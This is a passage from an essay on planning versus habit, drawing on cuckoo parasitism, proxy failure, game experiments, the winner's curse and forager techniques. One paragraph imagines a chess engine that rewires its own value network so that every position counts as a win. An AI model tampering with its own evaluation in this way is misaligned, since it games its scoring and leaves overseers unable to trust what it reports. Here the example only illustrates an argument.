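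The difference was in the calls. A lone reed warbler chick calls about 0.3 times a second, a blackbird or thrush chick about once, a whole brood of reed warblers 3.6 times and a cuckoo chick 5.6 times. When the researchers played the calls of a cuckoo or a reed warbler brood through a loudspeaker next to the blackbird or thrush, the parents fed it as much as they would a cuckoo. Playing the calls of a single warbler chick beside an ordinary brood didn't make the parents bring more food, so noise alone didn't explain the effect.

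Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999) found in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication and their exploitation* that reed warblers combine what they see with what they hear, which together indicate the chicks' hunger better than either cue alone. A cuckoo chick shows them only one open mouth where a brood would show several, and makes up for this by calling faster, so it calls more than a real brood but gets only the same amount of food.

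The parents worked harder when the loudspeaker came on, although the blackbird or thrush chick was no hungrier. They were responding to the calls, not to the hunger that usually causes them. They may still have been deliberating, because a planner that wanted well-fed chicks and took rapid calling as evidence of hunger would have made the same mistake. The experiments didn't test whether the parents would ignore the calls if they could discover that a loudspeaker was making them.

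### When learning to recognise chicks does harm

Reed warblers often reject an egg that looks unlike their own, yet they accept a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like theirs. In 1993 the biologist Arnon Lotem proposed that this is because of how birds learn. Hosts learn what their own eggs look like from the eggs they find in their nest. If they learned to recognise chicks in the same way, a bird whose first nest contained a cuckoo would learn that its young look like cuckoos and would reject its own chicks for the rest of its life.

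A simplified calculation shows how much harm this could do. Suppose a cuckoo takes over one nest in five, and a brood of the bird's own yields four young. A bird that abandons a cuckoo chick has time for a late replacement brood, which yields 1.2 young on average. The table shows how many young a bird raises from one later brood if it accepts every chick, and how many if it learns from its first brood.

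| First brood | Later brood | Chance | Accepts every chick | Learns from first brood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 64% | 4 | 4 |
| Own | Cuckoo | 16% | 0 | 1.2 |
| Cuckoo | Own | 16% | 4 | 0 |
| Cuckoo | Cuckoo | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 3.2 | 2.75 |

Learning gains a host 1.2 young when its own brood comes first and the cuckoo second, and loses it 4 when the order is reversed. The two orders are equally likely at any rate of parasitism, provided the rate stays the same from one brood to the next. So learning helps only if getting rid of a cuckoo chick is worth more than a whole brood. It can't be worth that much here, because the host's own eggs are already gone by the time it sees the chick.

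Eggs are different because the cuckoo removes only one of the host's eggs when it lays, so the host can still learn what its own eggs look like. A young host with a cuckoo's egg in its first nest learns to treat both kinds as its own. It will accept cuckoo eggs in future, but it won't throw out all its own.

Davies reports estimates of how egg rejection affects the number of young a reed warbler raises when the cuckoo's egg closely resembles its own. A bird that accepts every egg raises 4 young if no cuckoo has visited and none if one has. A bird that tries to reject cuckoo eggs picks the wrong egg 30% of the time and often cracks some of its own, so it averages 3.6 young without a cuckoo's visit and 1.75 with one. At the same one-in-five risk of a visit, a bird that learned its eggs from its first nest would average 3.22 young from a later one, slightly more than the 3.2 from accepting every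 egg. If the cuckoo's egg were so different that the bird never made a mistake or broke any eggs of its own, the average would rise to 3.68.

If Lotem is right, hosts should be pickier about chicks when the parasite grows up alongside their own young, because they would usually have their own chicks to learn from. Parasites should in turn have evolved to look more like the host's chicks. The evidence fits this. For example, *Vidua* finches grow up in mixed broods and have mouth patterns like those of their hosts' young. But this is only a correlation, and Davies noted that nobody had yet tested whether those hosts learn what their chicks look like.

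The model also covers only learned recognition. Grim, Kleven and Mikulica (2003), in *Nestling discrimination without recognition*, suggested that hosts might defend themselves without knowing what their own chicks should look like. In their study, reed warblers deserted about 15% of the cuckoo chicks. A bird might, for instance, abandon any brood that needed feeding for much longer than usual. It couldn't learn to reject its own young by following such a rule, so Lotem's argument wouldn't apply.

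### Supernormal stimuli and evolutionary traps

Herring gulls will prefer a model egg to one of their own if the model is slightly larger and more finely speckled. An exaggerated cue that works better than the real thing is called a *supernormal stimulus*. This preference would do a gull no harm as long as every egg in its nest was a gull's. It can do harm when the nest contains other eggs, just as trusting the reddest fruit harmed the forager. Davies points out that cuckoo eggs also tend to be larger and more finely speckled than those of their hosts, so an exact copy of the host's egg may not be the best way to fool the host.

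Not every striking feature of a parasite works like this. In *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo*, Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999) reddened the mouths of robin, dunnock and reed warbler chicks, and the parents gave them no more food than before. People had long supposed that parents found the cuckoo chick's bright red mouth irresistible.

Calls seem to be more effective, at least for some hosts. *Host manipulation via begging call structure in the brood-parasitic shiny cowbird* reports that each syllable of the cowbird chick's trembling call prompts as much feeding as one complete call from a wren chick. Great tits, which have no history with brood parasites, responded in much the same way as wrens, so the cowbird probably exploits a feeding rule that many birds share.

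But even this rule has exceptions. In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) played cuckoo calls to barn swallows, which cuckoos rarely use as hosts, and the parents fed their chicks less often than in silence. The cuckoo recordings were quieter than the swallow recordings, which might explain why they had less effect. Quietness less easily explains why the parents fed less than in silence, but the silent session always came first, so the order of the sessions might have contributed.

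An *evolutionary trap* occurs when a rule that used to serve an animal well leads it to a bad choice because its surroundings have changed. In one well-documented case, people have cleared North American forests over the last two hundred years, and brown-headed cowbirds have spread into areas where many forest birds had never met them. It had been safe for those birds to sit on whatever eggs were in the nest, but now that cowbirds lay eggs there too, the same rule leads many of them to raise cowbird chicks.

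Hosoi and Rothstein, cited by Davies, compared these new hosts with grassland and scrub birds that have lived with cowbirds for much longer. The old hosts reject foreign eggs more often, and the species that lose more young to cowbirds reject more. Among new hosts, rejection isn't related to losses. This is good evidence that hosts gradually evolve defences against cowbirds. But a bird that accepts a foreign egg may have a reason other than its species' lack of time to evolve rejection. Some birds have bills too small to remove a thick-shelled egg, so they can only accept it or abandon the nest, and abandoning the nest may be worse.

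### Do these cues fail?

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, the neuroscientist Yohan John and colleagues treat such cases as examples of *proxy failure*, a broader concept related to Goodhart's law. A "regulator" has a goal that it can't observe directly, so it rewards or selects "agents" according to a proxy for that goal. In the warblers' nest, the parent is the regulator, raising young is its goal, the chick is the agent and begging is the proxy.

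They expect pressure towards failure when what happens to the agents depends on the proxy and there is some way to produce the proxy without serving the goal. The agents don't need to have intentions, and the pressure may not lead to failure. Parents that are too easily fooled leave fewer descendants, so selection favours parents that are harder to fool, and some signals are hard to fake because they depend directly on the quality they indicate.

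The result may be an arms race, which they illustrate with the one between mother and embryo in primates. Early in pregnancy, the mother's body once relied on luteinizing hormone as a sign that the embryo was viable. Embryos then evolved a hormone that mimics it. Mothers came to require more of the signal and embryos produced more, until embryos were making enormous amounts in a form that lasts longer in the blood.

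The most serious published objection is to the word "failure". Pernu (2024), in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, argues that whether a proxy fails depends on how broadly one views the system. For example, if peacocks' long tails no longer indicate health, a peahen that chooses a long-tailed mate seems to have been fooled. But if other peahens also like long tails, her sons will inherit a trait that attracts mates, and she may end up with more grandchildren than a peahen that chose differently.

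Braganza, John and colleagues (2024), in *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity*, reply that the commentaries on their article confirmed its main claim, that all these cases involve the same phenomenon. The original article had also said that any claim of failure must refer to a particular regulator's goal. That answers part of the objection, but the period over which we judge the goal also matters. Feeding a cuckoo is disastrous for that year's brood, but accepting every chick may still be the best rule available over a lifetime. So exploitation doesn't show that an animal's rule is bad.

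### Where opponents have made animals more discerning

Cuckoos have also made their hosts harder to fool. Birds that nest in holes, where a cuckoo can't lay, and birds that feed their chicks on seeds, which don't suit a young cuckoo, rarely reject odd eggs. Suitable hosts reject them much more often, so Davies concludes that rejection evolved in response to cuckoos. Cuckoos have evolved in turn to lay in the afternoon, when warblers are more often away, and to take less than ten seconds. Experiments with model eggs show that warblers reject more eggs if they appear at dawn or if a stuffed cuckoo is sitting on the nest.

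Being suspicious has a price, however. On the estimates given earlier, accepting and rejecting a well-matched egg are equally good when the share of nests with a cuckoo egg, *p*, satisfies

4(1 − *p*) = 3.6(1 − *p*) + 1.75*p*,

which gives a *p* of about 19%. Across Britain the rate is about 6%, and reed warblers accepted 97% of well-matched model eggs. When they had seen a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, they rejected 56%. Their behaviour also follows the local risk. At Wicken Fen in Cambridgeshire, parasitism fell from 22% of nests in 1985 to between 2% and 6% a decade later, and rejection of badly matched eggs fell from 75% of nests to 25%. Davies reports that this was too fast for genetic change, so individual birds were probably adjusting. The University of Cambridge describes later experiments there in which Rose Thorogood and Nicholas Davies found that warblers also use their neighbours'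 alarm calls when deciding whether to eject an egg.

Recognising a cuckoo's egg doesn't always help the host. Great spotted cuckoos lay in the nests of magpies, which can often raise some of their own young beside the cuckoo chick. There is experimental evidence that if a magpie rejects the egg, these cuckoos punish it by destroying its brood. A magpie may therefore do better by accepting the egg, like the profit-maximiser that cut its output when it faced a stubborn rival.

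None of these studies compares an animal that plans with one that acts from habit. As with the vervet monkeys' alarm calls, we can't tell from behaviour alone whether a suspicious warbler is working out the risk or following a simple rule. Either way, the cuckoo's success confirms that rule-followers get cheated too. Lotem's argument supports the commenter more, because in that case an opponent makes a learner learn the wrong thing, and a fixed rule does better. But a bird that understood cuckoos would avoid that mistake.

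Such a bird would gain little from this understanding alone. In the chick example, it would abandon every cuckoo and keep all its own young, averaging 3.44 young a brood, compared with 3.2 for a bird that accepts every chick. At the British rate of 6%, its advantage would be less than 2%, and a brain that needed slightly more energy could easily cancel that. As in Robalino and Robson's model, the understanding would be more useful if the bird could also apply it in new situations.

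## Laboratory studies: how people plan, compete and value outcomes

It is easier to find out whether people plan than whether warblers do, because researchers can invent a game, explain the rules to people, and watch how they play before habits form.

### How far people look ahead

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) asked 46 volunteers to move between six boxes on a computer screen. Two buttons led from each box to two others, and every move won or lost a fixed amount. The volunteers had to make between two and eight moves and finish with the highest total they could. Eight moves allow 256 routes.

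On half the trials, the volunteers had to choose the whole route before making the first move, so they couldn't just react to each win or loss. A model in which people work out every route to the end and favour the best one predicted 77% of their choices, compared with 50% for guessing. A model in which planners sometimes stop thinking early did better still, and far better than one in which people repeat whatever was rewarded before, so the volunteers were planning.

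But the volunteers didn't think every route through. In one group, some moves lost 70 but opened the way to a gain of 140. The volunteers accepted this loss when the route was short. When the same moves came later in a longer route, they tended to avoid the loss and so missed the gain. Huys and colleagues suggest that people imagining a route often stop when they reach a large loss and never consider what comes after it, which they call pruning. In their best model, 40 of the 46 volunteers were more likely to stop after a large loss than elsewhere. The volunteers also gave losses about 1.4 times the weight of equal gains, but this didn't explain the pruning.

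In another group the large loss was 140, and there was always an equally good route that avoided it, so pruning saved effort without reducing earnings. With losses of 100 or 70, pruning did reduce earnings, but people pruned about as much. The volunteers chose the best of the routes they considered, but which routes they considered depended partly on a reflex. Pruning seems to be one of the unjustified rules that even a planner has to rely on at some point.

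Past rewards also interfered with planning. From one box, a move that lost 20 gave volunteers a chance to win 140 on the next move. With at least two moves left, they made that move 90% of the time. With only one move left, they could not reach the 140 and the other move would have gained 20, but they still made the losing move about 40% of the time. The box it led to seems to have become attractive in itself.

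Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a game with far more possibilities. Two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins. Their model of a player scores a position by counting patterns of pieces. It then searches through possible moves and replies, concentrating on the most promising lines and dropping those that look bad. It also leaves out some patterns at random, as a distracted player might.

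The model correctly predicted 41% of the moves that 40 people made, even though the researchers used none of those moves to set it up. People also took longer over positions in which the model searched for longer, and ten players whose eyes the researchers tracked tended to look at the squares that the model examined. Players don't need to do either of these things to win. These findings are more useful than another percentage point of correctly predicted moves would be, because they suggest that the players really were searching.

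Van Opheusden and colleagues' model fits people's choices best when it searches four to six moves ahead, which is further than players say they look and further than earlier studies found. The researchers warn that these plans are concrete only for the first few moves, and that the model often keeps searching after its decision is settled. When they made it stop sooner, the estimated depth was lower.

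The change in planning depth with practice is more reliable than the estimate of depth. Over five sessions, 30 people came to look about one move further ahead. Their rating on the Elo scale, which chess players use, rose by about 90 points, enough to score roughly 63% against their former selves. The researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking less. A thousand users of a phone version of the game also looked further ahead as they gained experience. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) relates the study to an old debate about whether experts mainly search further or recognise more patterns. The two may go together here, because stronger players also remembered the game's patterns better, which could let them evaluate positions faster.

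When the researchers raised the time limit from 5 to 20 seconds a move, people looked further ahead but played no better. By the model's estimates, they also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled out the benefit of looking further ahead.

People playing a game for the first time search much less. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, invented 121 board games, most of them new to the participants. In one study, 302 people played some of these games against each other, playing each game only once. In 37 of 41 games, the model that best explained their moves searched only one move ahead and scored each move by how much it advanced the player's own line and blocked the opponent's. A model that searched about five moves ahead explained their moves less well, although deeper search fitted about as well near the end of a game,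 when fewer moves remained.

Looking one move ahead and choosing the best result is still deliberative maximisation, with a very short search. It works because players of these games can score an unfinished position by counting patterns. Someone who can plan only a few steps ahead can't follow a decision's consequences all the way to grandchildren, but can similarly judge it by whether it serves a proxy goal, such as getting food or a better standing in the group.

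### Which options come to mind

These games give the player a list of options, such as two buttons or the empty squares on a board. Smaldino and Richerson (2012) point out in *The Origins of Options* that most research on decisions does the same. Someone deciding what to cook has to think of the options themselves.

Morris, Phillips and Cushman (2016), in *Habits of thought generate candidate actions for choice*, propose that people choose in two stages. First, a few options come to mind because they have generally been good in the past, whatever the present circumstances. The person then compares only these few by planning. For example, a cook whose oven has broken may still think of roast chicken first, then reject it because of the oven. An excellent cold dish that he rarely makes may never occur to him. *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value* (Morris,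 Phillips and colleagues, 2021) supports this account with nine experiments on 3,972 people in the United States.

A rough calculation shows how well this can work. Suppose the cook knows 100 dishes. Their usual value and their value tonight each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and he can accurately judge tonight's value of any dish he thinks of. On average, he gets:

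| Correlation between usual value and tonight's value | Makes his usual favourite | Compares his five usual favourites | Compares all 100 dishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

Comparing five dishes gives him nearly all the benefit of comparing a hundred when the past is a good guide, and still works much better than habit alone when it is no guide at all. Comparing only a few options may also protect him from some traps. The agent in the earlier example, which searched a hundred berry patches, would probably come across one that an opponent had disguised. A patch that someone has never visited has no good record, so it is less likely to come to mind. An opponent can get around this by putting the trap in front of him, as an advertiser would.

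These experiments are good evidence that people can deliberately maximise over a small set of options. Huys and colleagues' volunteers chose whole routes in advance, and van Opheusden and colleagues' players looked where someone searching through possible moves would look. None of the results suggests that people maximise over everything they could do.

### Buying from someone who knows more

Plans can go badly wrong when another person controls whether they succeed. Suppose you want to buy a company. Its value to the present owner is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100, and the owner knows the amount but you don't. The company would be worth one and a half times as much under your management. You can make one bid, and the owner will sell if it is at least what the company is worth to them now.

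Many people reason that the company is worth 50 to its owner on average, and so 75 to them, and that a bid of 60 should therefore earn them about 15. But the owner sells for 60 only when the company is worth 60 or less. The companies that change hands at that price are worth 30 to their owners on average, and 45 to the buyer, who loses 15 on each. In general, a successful bid of *b* buys a company worth

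1.5 × *b*/2 = 0.75*b*,

so the buyer loses a quarter of the bid on average. The best bid is zero.

People usually bid between 50 and 75. Such overbidding is known as the *winner's curse*, a relative of the optimiser's curse. The first formal claim of it came in 1971, when three petroleum engineers argued that oil companies had been overbidding for offshore leases. Thaler (1988) reports auctions of jars worth $8 each. The bidders' average estimate was only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. Bidders who had overestimated a jar's value were more likely to win it.

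A natural explanation is that buyers fail to think about the seller. Charness and Levin (2009) tested this in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* by removing the seller while keeping the arithmetic almost the same. Participants saw 100 cards with values from 0 to 99 turned face down and shuffled. They made a bid and picked a card. If the bid was at least the card's value, they paid the bid and received one and a half times the value.

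People still bid too much. Across versions, the average bid ranged from 29 to 39, and the share of zero bids from 8% to 40%. Boredom with bidding zero doesn't seem to be the reason, because more than four-fifths of bids were also too high when the values ran from 20 to 119, which made 40 the best bid and a profitable one.

Charness and Levin then simplified the problem by putting only two values on the cards, 0 and 99. The only bids worth considering are 0, which breaks even, and 99, which wins 49.5 half the time and loses 99 the other half. Most participants saw that bids in between made no sense, but many bid 99, and only 30% to 59% of bids were zero. People who had worked out part of the problem could lose more than people who had worked out none of it. Bidding 99 in this game loses about 25 on average, while bidding 68 without much thought in the original loses about 12.

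The mistake mostly disappeared when Charness and Levin wrote out the possible gains and losses for each bid and asked people to choose between them as lotteries. About 80% chose the best one. So most people who overbid did so because they had trouble with what Charness and Levin call contingent reasoning, not because they liked risk. Here, contingent reasoning means asking what a successful bid would imply about a card's value.

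The commenter needs cases like this, in which buyers deliberately pursue a profit, use a faulty model of the situation, and do worse than someone who never buys from people who know more than they do. But whether that cautious rule does better depends on the market. If the company were worth two and a half times as much to the buyer as to the seller, the companies sold at a bid of 60 would be worth 75 to the buyer on average. The same bid that lost money would then make money on average, while someone who never buys would still get nothing.

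People misread the unfavourable odds and overbid even when a pack of cards, rather than an informed seller, creates those odds. These losses therefore don't show that people misunderstand opponents.

Experience helps, but slowly. Charness and Levin's participants improved only slightly over 30 rounds of each game. Charness and Levin also cite Kagel and Levin, who found that very experienced bidders avoid the winner's curse, and Harrison and List, who found that experienced traders largely avoid it in their familiar role but often fall for it in an unfamiliar one. The traders seem to have learned good rules for their familiar role without learning to reason in general about what a successful bid implies.

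### How many steps people reason about each other

The seller's decision in the company game is simple, but in many conflicts each person has to guess what the other will do, knowing that the other is guessing too. Economists use a guessing game to measure how many steps of this reasoning people do. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

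If the others choose at random, they will average 50, and the best guess is about 33. If they have all worked this out, the best guess is about 22, and after another step it is about 15. Someone who expected everyone to continue this reasoning without end would choose 0. In experiments with this game published in 1995, Rosemarie Nagel found that few people chose 0 at first and that many chose numbers near 33 or 22. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) estimated that an average of about one and a half steps of reasoning fits people's choices in many games.

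A short chain of reasoning can be a good one. If the other players average 36, the winning number is 24, and a player who reasoned all the way to 0 loses. A player who stops after two steps may be unable to go further, or may correctly expect the others to stop sooner, and we can't tell which from the guess alone.

A person's depth of reasoning in one game also doesn't carry over to every other game. The step-by-step model, which economists call *level-k*, has explained overbidding in some auctions. But Charness and Levin show that it predicts bids of zero in their card game, even if we treat the computer as a player choosing at random. Koch and Penczynski report that very few bidders base their decision on beliefs about the others in auctions where the item has the same unknown value to everyone.

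Collins and colleagues' games come closer to testing the ability that Robalino and Robson expected selection to favour, using what you know about others in a new situation. The novices did take the opponent into account, since a model that included a player's own progress but not the need to block the opponent fitted their moves less well. Another 314 people watched recordings of these games and predicted what a player should do next, and the same one-step model generally matched their predictions best. However, everyone knew from the rules what the opponent wanted. Robalino and Robson's agents had to learn this from one another's choices, as people do in ordinary life, and that is much harder.

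### Training an adversary

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built an opponent to test more directly whether opponents can exploit people. They used a simple game in which a player repeatedly chooses between a left and a right square, and sees a smiling face for a reward or a sad face for none.

The researchers first trained a neural network on the choices of 484 people to predict a person's next choice after any sequence of rewards. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to get the first to choose one particular square, the target, as often as possible. Before each choice, the adversary sets which squares would give a reward if chosen. It can't simply assign more rewards to the target, because it has to assign exactly 25 to each square over the whole game.

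The adversary learned to put rewards on the target when the player was likely to choose it, and to use up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to notice them. Dezfouli and colleagues tried it on 157 new people, who chose the target 70% of the time, instead of the 50% we might expect from equal rewards. The adversary did slightly better, at 76%, against the network it had trained on. The method also steered people towards the adversary's goals in a task that required them to hold back a response and in a two-player exchange game. In that game, the researchers also trained an adversary to bring about a fair outcome.

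The 70% measures how well the adversary steered people, not how much it harmed them. A player who always chose the same square would collect exactly 25 rewards. One who tossed a coin each time would also average 25, and would choose the target about half the time whatever the adversary did. Steering people towards the target would harm them only if the target were bad for them in some other way, for example if the adversary were selling it.

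To be steered by an adversary, a player must learn from rewards but doesn't need to plan. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against a standard learning program that keeps a running estimate of each square's value and favours the higher one. The program chose the target square 73% of the time, about as often as people did. So the experiment supports the commenter's worry about opponents, but not the idea that deliberate maximisers suffer more from them than simpler learners do. A player who suspected an adversary might do better by tossing a coin, but the learning program has no way to switch to that strategy.

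Opponents can also attack the senses. *Adversarial images* are pictures with tiny changes that make image-recognition programs misidentify them. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that such changes affect people's answers too, but far less than the programs', so this way of exploiting human vision doesn't work very well.

### Wanting the feeling or wanting the thing

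A deliberative maximiser uses an evaluator to score the outcomes it expects, and its goal can be either the outcomes that score well or the high score itself. Suppose a chess engine could make a move that rewired its own value network so that every position counted as a win. An ordinary engine would not choose this move, because its present network scores moves by the positions they lead to, and rewiring the network does not improve the position. An engine designed to get the highest possible score from its network would rewire it at once.

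In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, while you believed that they were real. He thought that people would refuse to plug in, and concluded that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. On this view people resemble the ordinary engine. Someone who wants to raise a child would give the machine a low score because they wouldn't actually be raising a child.

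But people might refuse for other reasons, such as distrust of the machine or reluctance to give up the life they have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking people whether they would leave if they learned that they had been in such a machine all along. Most of those told they would wake up in prison preferred to stay, while those told they would wake up as a rich artist were about evenly divided.

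If people cared only about living in the real world, they should leave in both cases. If they cared only about good experiences, most should presumably leave for a life of wealth and art, unless they thought their present life was better. The even split suggests that many people favour the life they are used to, as De Brigard argued. Refusing to plug in is therefore weaker evidence than Nozick thought. But the reversed answers don't show that people want only pleasant feelings, and all these answers are guesses about a situation nobody has been in.

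People's behaviour gives some support to both sides. Drugs produce good feelings without the achievements that usually cause them, and someone who has a drink to relax after work is deliberately planning for a feeling. So is someone who chooses an artificially sweetened drink, which provides the taste of sugar without the calories that made the taste useful. In these cases, people knowingly separate the reward from what it used to track.

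Addiction is less clear as evidence for deliberate maximising. Many smokers want to stop, and some throw away their cigarettes so that they can't smoke later. They are planning against their own craving, like Samuelson and Swinkels' agent who avoids the steakhouse. The craving itself may be more like the pull felt by Huys and colleagues' volunteers, who were drawn to a box that had often led to a reward even when it no longer could. Such a pull can override a plan, but it isn't evidence of planning. And most people who could spend their lives pursuing drugs don't, which would be hard to explain if they wanted only the feeling.

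People also value activities that lead to nothing further. In Collins and colleagues' study, players could offer each other a draw. An exploratory analysis suggests that when a game was fun, players were willing to refuse a draw and play on, even if they expected to earn slightly less. The games that other people expected to be fun tended to be evenly balanced and to reward thinking. So people sometimes seem to enjoy thinking about a problem for its own sake. Similarly, the best reward functions for the simulated birds included a reward for trying something new.

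### From volunteers to ancestors

Most of these volunteers were students or people who had signed up online, and many had spent years at school solving artificial problems. Natural selection didn't necessarily favour the abilities they showed. People can read, for example, even though writing is far too recent for natural selection to have produced a special ability for it. The board-game experiments show that people with a modern upbringing can plan several moves ahead, but not how often our ancestors planned in this way or whether those who did had more descendants.

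Failures are just as hard to interpret. No ancestor had to make a single sealed bid for a company equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100. A person who overbids in that task may still be suspicious when a neighbour known for cheating is too eager to sell a goat. Pruning is a better candidate for an inherited tendency, because people did it whether or not it cost them money. But a habit learned in childhood could be just as hard to override, and a study of 46 volunteers from one university can't show whether pruning is inherited or learned. Finding it in people who never went to school, or in other animals, would be stronger evidence that it is inherited.

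Wei Ji Ma, one of van Opheusden's co-authors, said in a statement published by Medical Xpress (2023) that researchers still need to connect planning in the laboratory to planning in real life. For the commenter's claim, the biggest difference between the two is probably the goal. The commenter was talking about a nebulous goal, but in nearly all these experiments the researchers told people what to aim for and how they would be scored, and the results arrived within minutes. People were fairly good at maximising a quantity that someone else had defined for them.

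## Field studies: foraging, inherited techniques and family size

Hunters have to work out their own options and how to score them, so hunting shows whether people still plan when they are given neither. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, thought that hunter-gatherers had little use for such abilities and could have managed with a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's. He concluded that natural selection couldn't have produced the brain they have. In *The cognitive niche* (2010), the psychologist Steven Pinker replies that foragers need this brain because they live by reasoning about plants, animals and one another.

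### Outwitting prey

Almost every food except fruit is part of another organism, which does better if nothing eats it. Plants and animals have therefore evolved defences such as speed, armour and poison, and the animals that eat them have evolved ways around these. John Tooby and the anthropologist Irven DeVore proposed that humans overcome such defences by thinking. A hunter can invent a trap in an afternoon, but his prey needs many generations to evolve a defence against it. Pinker adds that prehistoric people probably wiped out many large animals when they first reached new regions.

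He illustrates the idea with the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's description of how the Yanomamö hunt armadillos, which live in long burrows several feet underground. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by the cloud of insects at its entrance. They light crusts from old termite nests, which burn slowly and give off heavy smoke, and fan the smoke inside. Smoke rising elsewhere reveals the other entrances, which the hunters seal with dirt. Then they put their ears to the ground, listen for the animal and dig.

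Once, after the hunters had dug several holes and found nothing, one of them tore down a vine, knotted the end and pushed it into the burrow, twirling it so that the knot made a noise. The others marked where they heard it. He broke off the vine at the entrance and laid it on the ground along the line of the burrow, and they dug at the marked spot and found the armadillo. A creature of pure habit would have kept digging at random. The man may have learned the technique from someone else, but he used it to work out where to dig when he couldn't see the armadillo.

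The commenter listed opponents among the maximiser's handicaps. When the opponent is prey, it looks more like a reason to plan, since an animal that only digs fails to catch the armadillo in its burrow. But planning gives this advantage only if the opponent can't plan too. If a group attacks its neighbours at night, the neighbours can post a guard the next evening. A planner among people may therefore need all its ability just to keep up with them.

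The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan's data, which Pinker cites, show how long hunting takes to learn. Men in hunter-gatherer societies eat more calories than they produce until they are 18. Their output peaks at 32, stays level until about 45 and then declines gently until 65. Strength alone would probably give an earlier peak, so Pinker concludes that hunting depends on knowledge. That knowledge could include many good habits as well as a better model of how animals behave, and we can't tell from the curve how much each contributes.

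Ecologists also compare foragers' choices with a model in which foragers maximise the energy they gain per hour. Suppose a hunter averages 1,000 calories an hour and finds an armadillo's burrow. If digging the animal out takes three hours and yields 2,400 calories, he would get only 800 an hour, so the model predicts that he will walk on. In a poor season, when he averages 600, it predicts that he will dig. But a hunter who followed a local saying that armadillos are for hungry months would make the same choices. As Birch cautions, behaviour that fits the model doesn't show that anyone has done the calculation. A better test would be to give the hunter a shovel that halves the digging time. Digging then yields 1,600 calories an hour, so a planner should start digging in good seasons too.

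### Tools that nobody fully understands

Foragers plan with tools and methods they mostly inherited. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, describe how the Central Inuit of Arctic Canada hunted seals at their breathing holes in winter. The hunter smelled the hole to check that a seal still used it. He felt the shape of the chamber under the ice with a curved piece of antler and planned his thrust. Then he covered most of the hole with snow, tied a bit of down over the rest, and waited, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. He planned the thrust himself, but earlier hunters had worked out the harpoon, the antler probe and the trick with the down.

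The people who first made these things may not have understood them well either. *Causal Cognition, Force Dynamics and Early Hunting Technologies* argues the opposite for bows, which people in Africa probably used from about 64,000 to 70,000 years ago. It claims that a bow hunter must understand that a bent branch stores energy that can drive an arrow forward. Some understanding of this kind seems necessary, but a maker could have it without knowing why one bow works better than another.

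Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood investigated this among the Hadza, foragers in northern Tanzania. More than 95% of Hadza men own a bow, and boys start making their own at about three. According to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), Harris and Wood interviewed 64 skilled bow-makers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps. They asked how small changes to a bow would affect its noise or the speed of its arrows. For example, they asked whether a stronger pull or a bigger gap between the string and the bow would make the arrow faster, slower or neither.

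The researchers compared the answers with what engineers and experimenters have found. The bow-makers understood some of the trade-offs but not others, and some of their design choices seemed to follow custom. Older men didn't know more than younger ones, although a modest correlation, such as 0.25, would go undetected in a sample of 64 about half the time. If age really makes no difference, what men learn about hunting between 18 and 32 probably isn't the mechanics of bows.

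Some techniques work even though their users explain them in conflicting ways. Many fish that Fijians eat contain toxins that are especially dangerous in pregnancy, and Boyd and colleagues report that local taboos stop pregnant and breastfeeding women from eating these fish. The women agree about which fish to avoid but give quite different reasons. They learn the taboos mainly from prestigious women. So a woman can avoid poisoning without knowing what the toxin is or whose explanation is right.

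Some varieties of cassava, or manioc, release cyanide, and people make them safe through a long series of steps. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of people who have passed these steps on for generations without understanding what each one does.

### When copying beats redesign

Suppose a cook inherits a recipe with ten steps. Seven remove a poison and three do nothing. She thinks about each step and drops the ones that seem useless, judging each step correctly nine times out of ten. She will probably drop most of the useless steps. But the chance that she keeps all seven necessary ones is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, so she is slightly more likely than not to spoil the recipe. To have a 95% chance of keeping all seven, she would have to be right about each step more than 99% of the time.

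If a cook left out a step that removes poison and fell ill the same evening, she would soon put it back. If the poison did harm only after years of meals, the shorter recipe would seem just as good and take less work. Like the forager's familiar berry patch, the inherited recipe is a dependable option, and someone who trusts her own estimate too much gives it up for something worse.

Children seem to copy in a way that avoids this mistake. Boyd and colleagues describe experiments in which an adult opens a puzzle box using some steps that are visibly unnecessary. Children in both Western and small-scale societies copy every step. Chimpanzees mostly skip the unnecessary ones and so open the box more efficiently. Copying every step is still the better method for preparing cassava, where the purpose of a step is hard to see.

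But a copied technique can be out of date. Suppose a technique is worth 10 units when it suits current conditions and nothing when it doesn't, and conditions change in one generation out of ten. People who work out the technique for themselves always get it right but use up 2 units of effort, which leaves them with 8. The first few imitators copy people who were all right a generation ago, so they average 9 and imitation spreads. As it spreads, imitators increasingly copy other imitators, whose technique may already be out of date. With these numbers, imitation stops spreading when about 56% of people do it, and by then everyone averages 8, the same as before anyone imitated.

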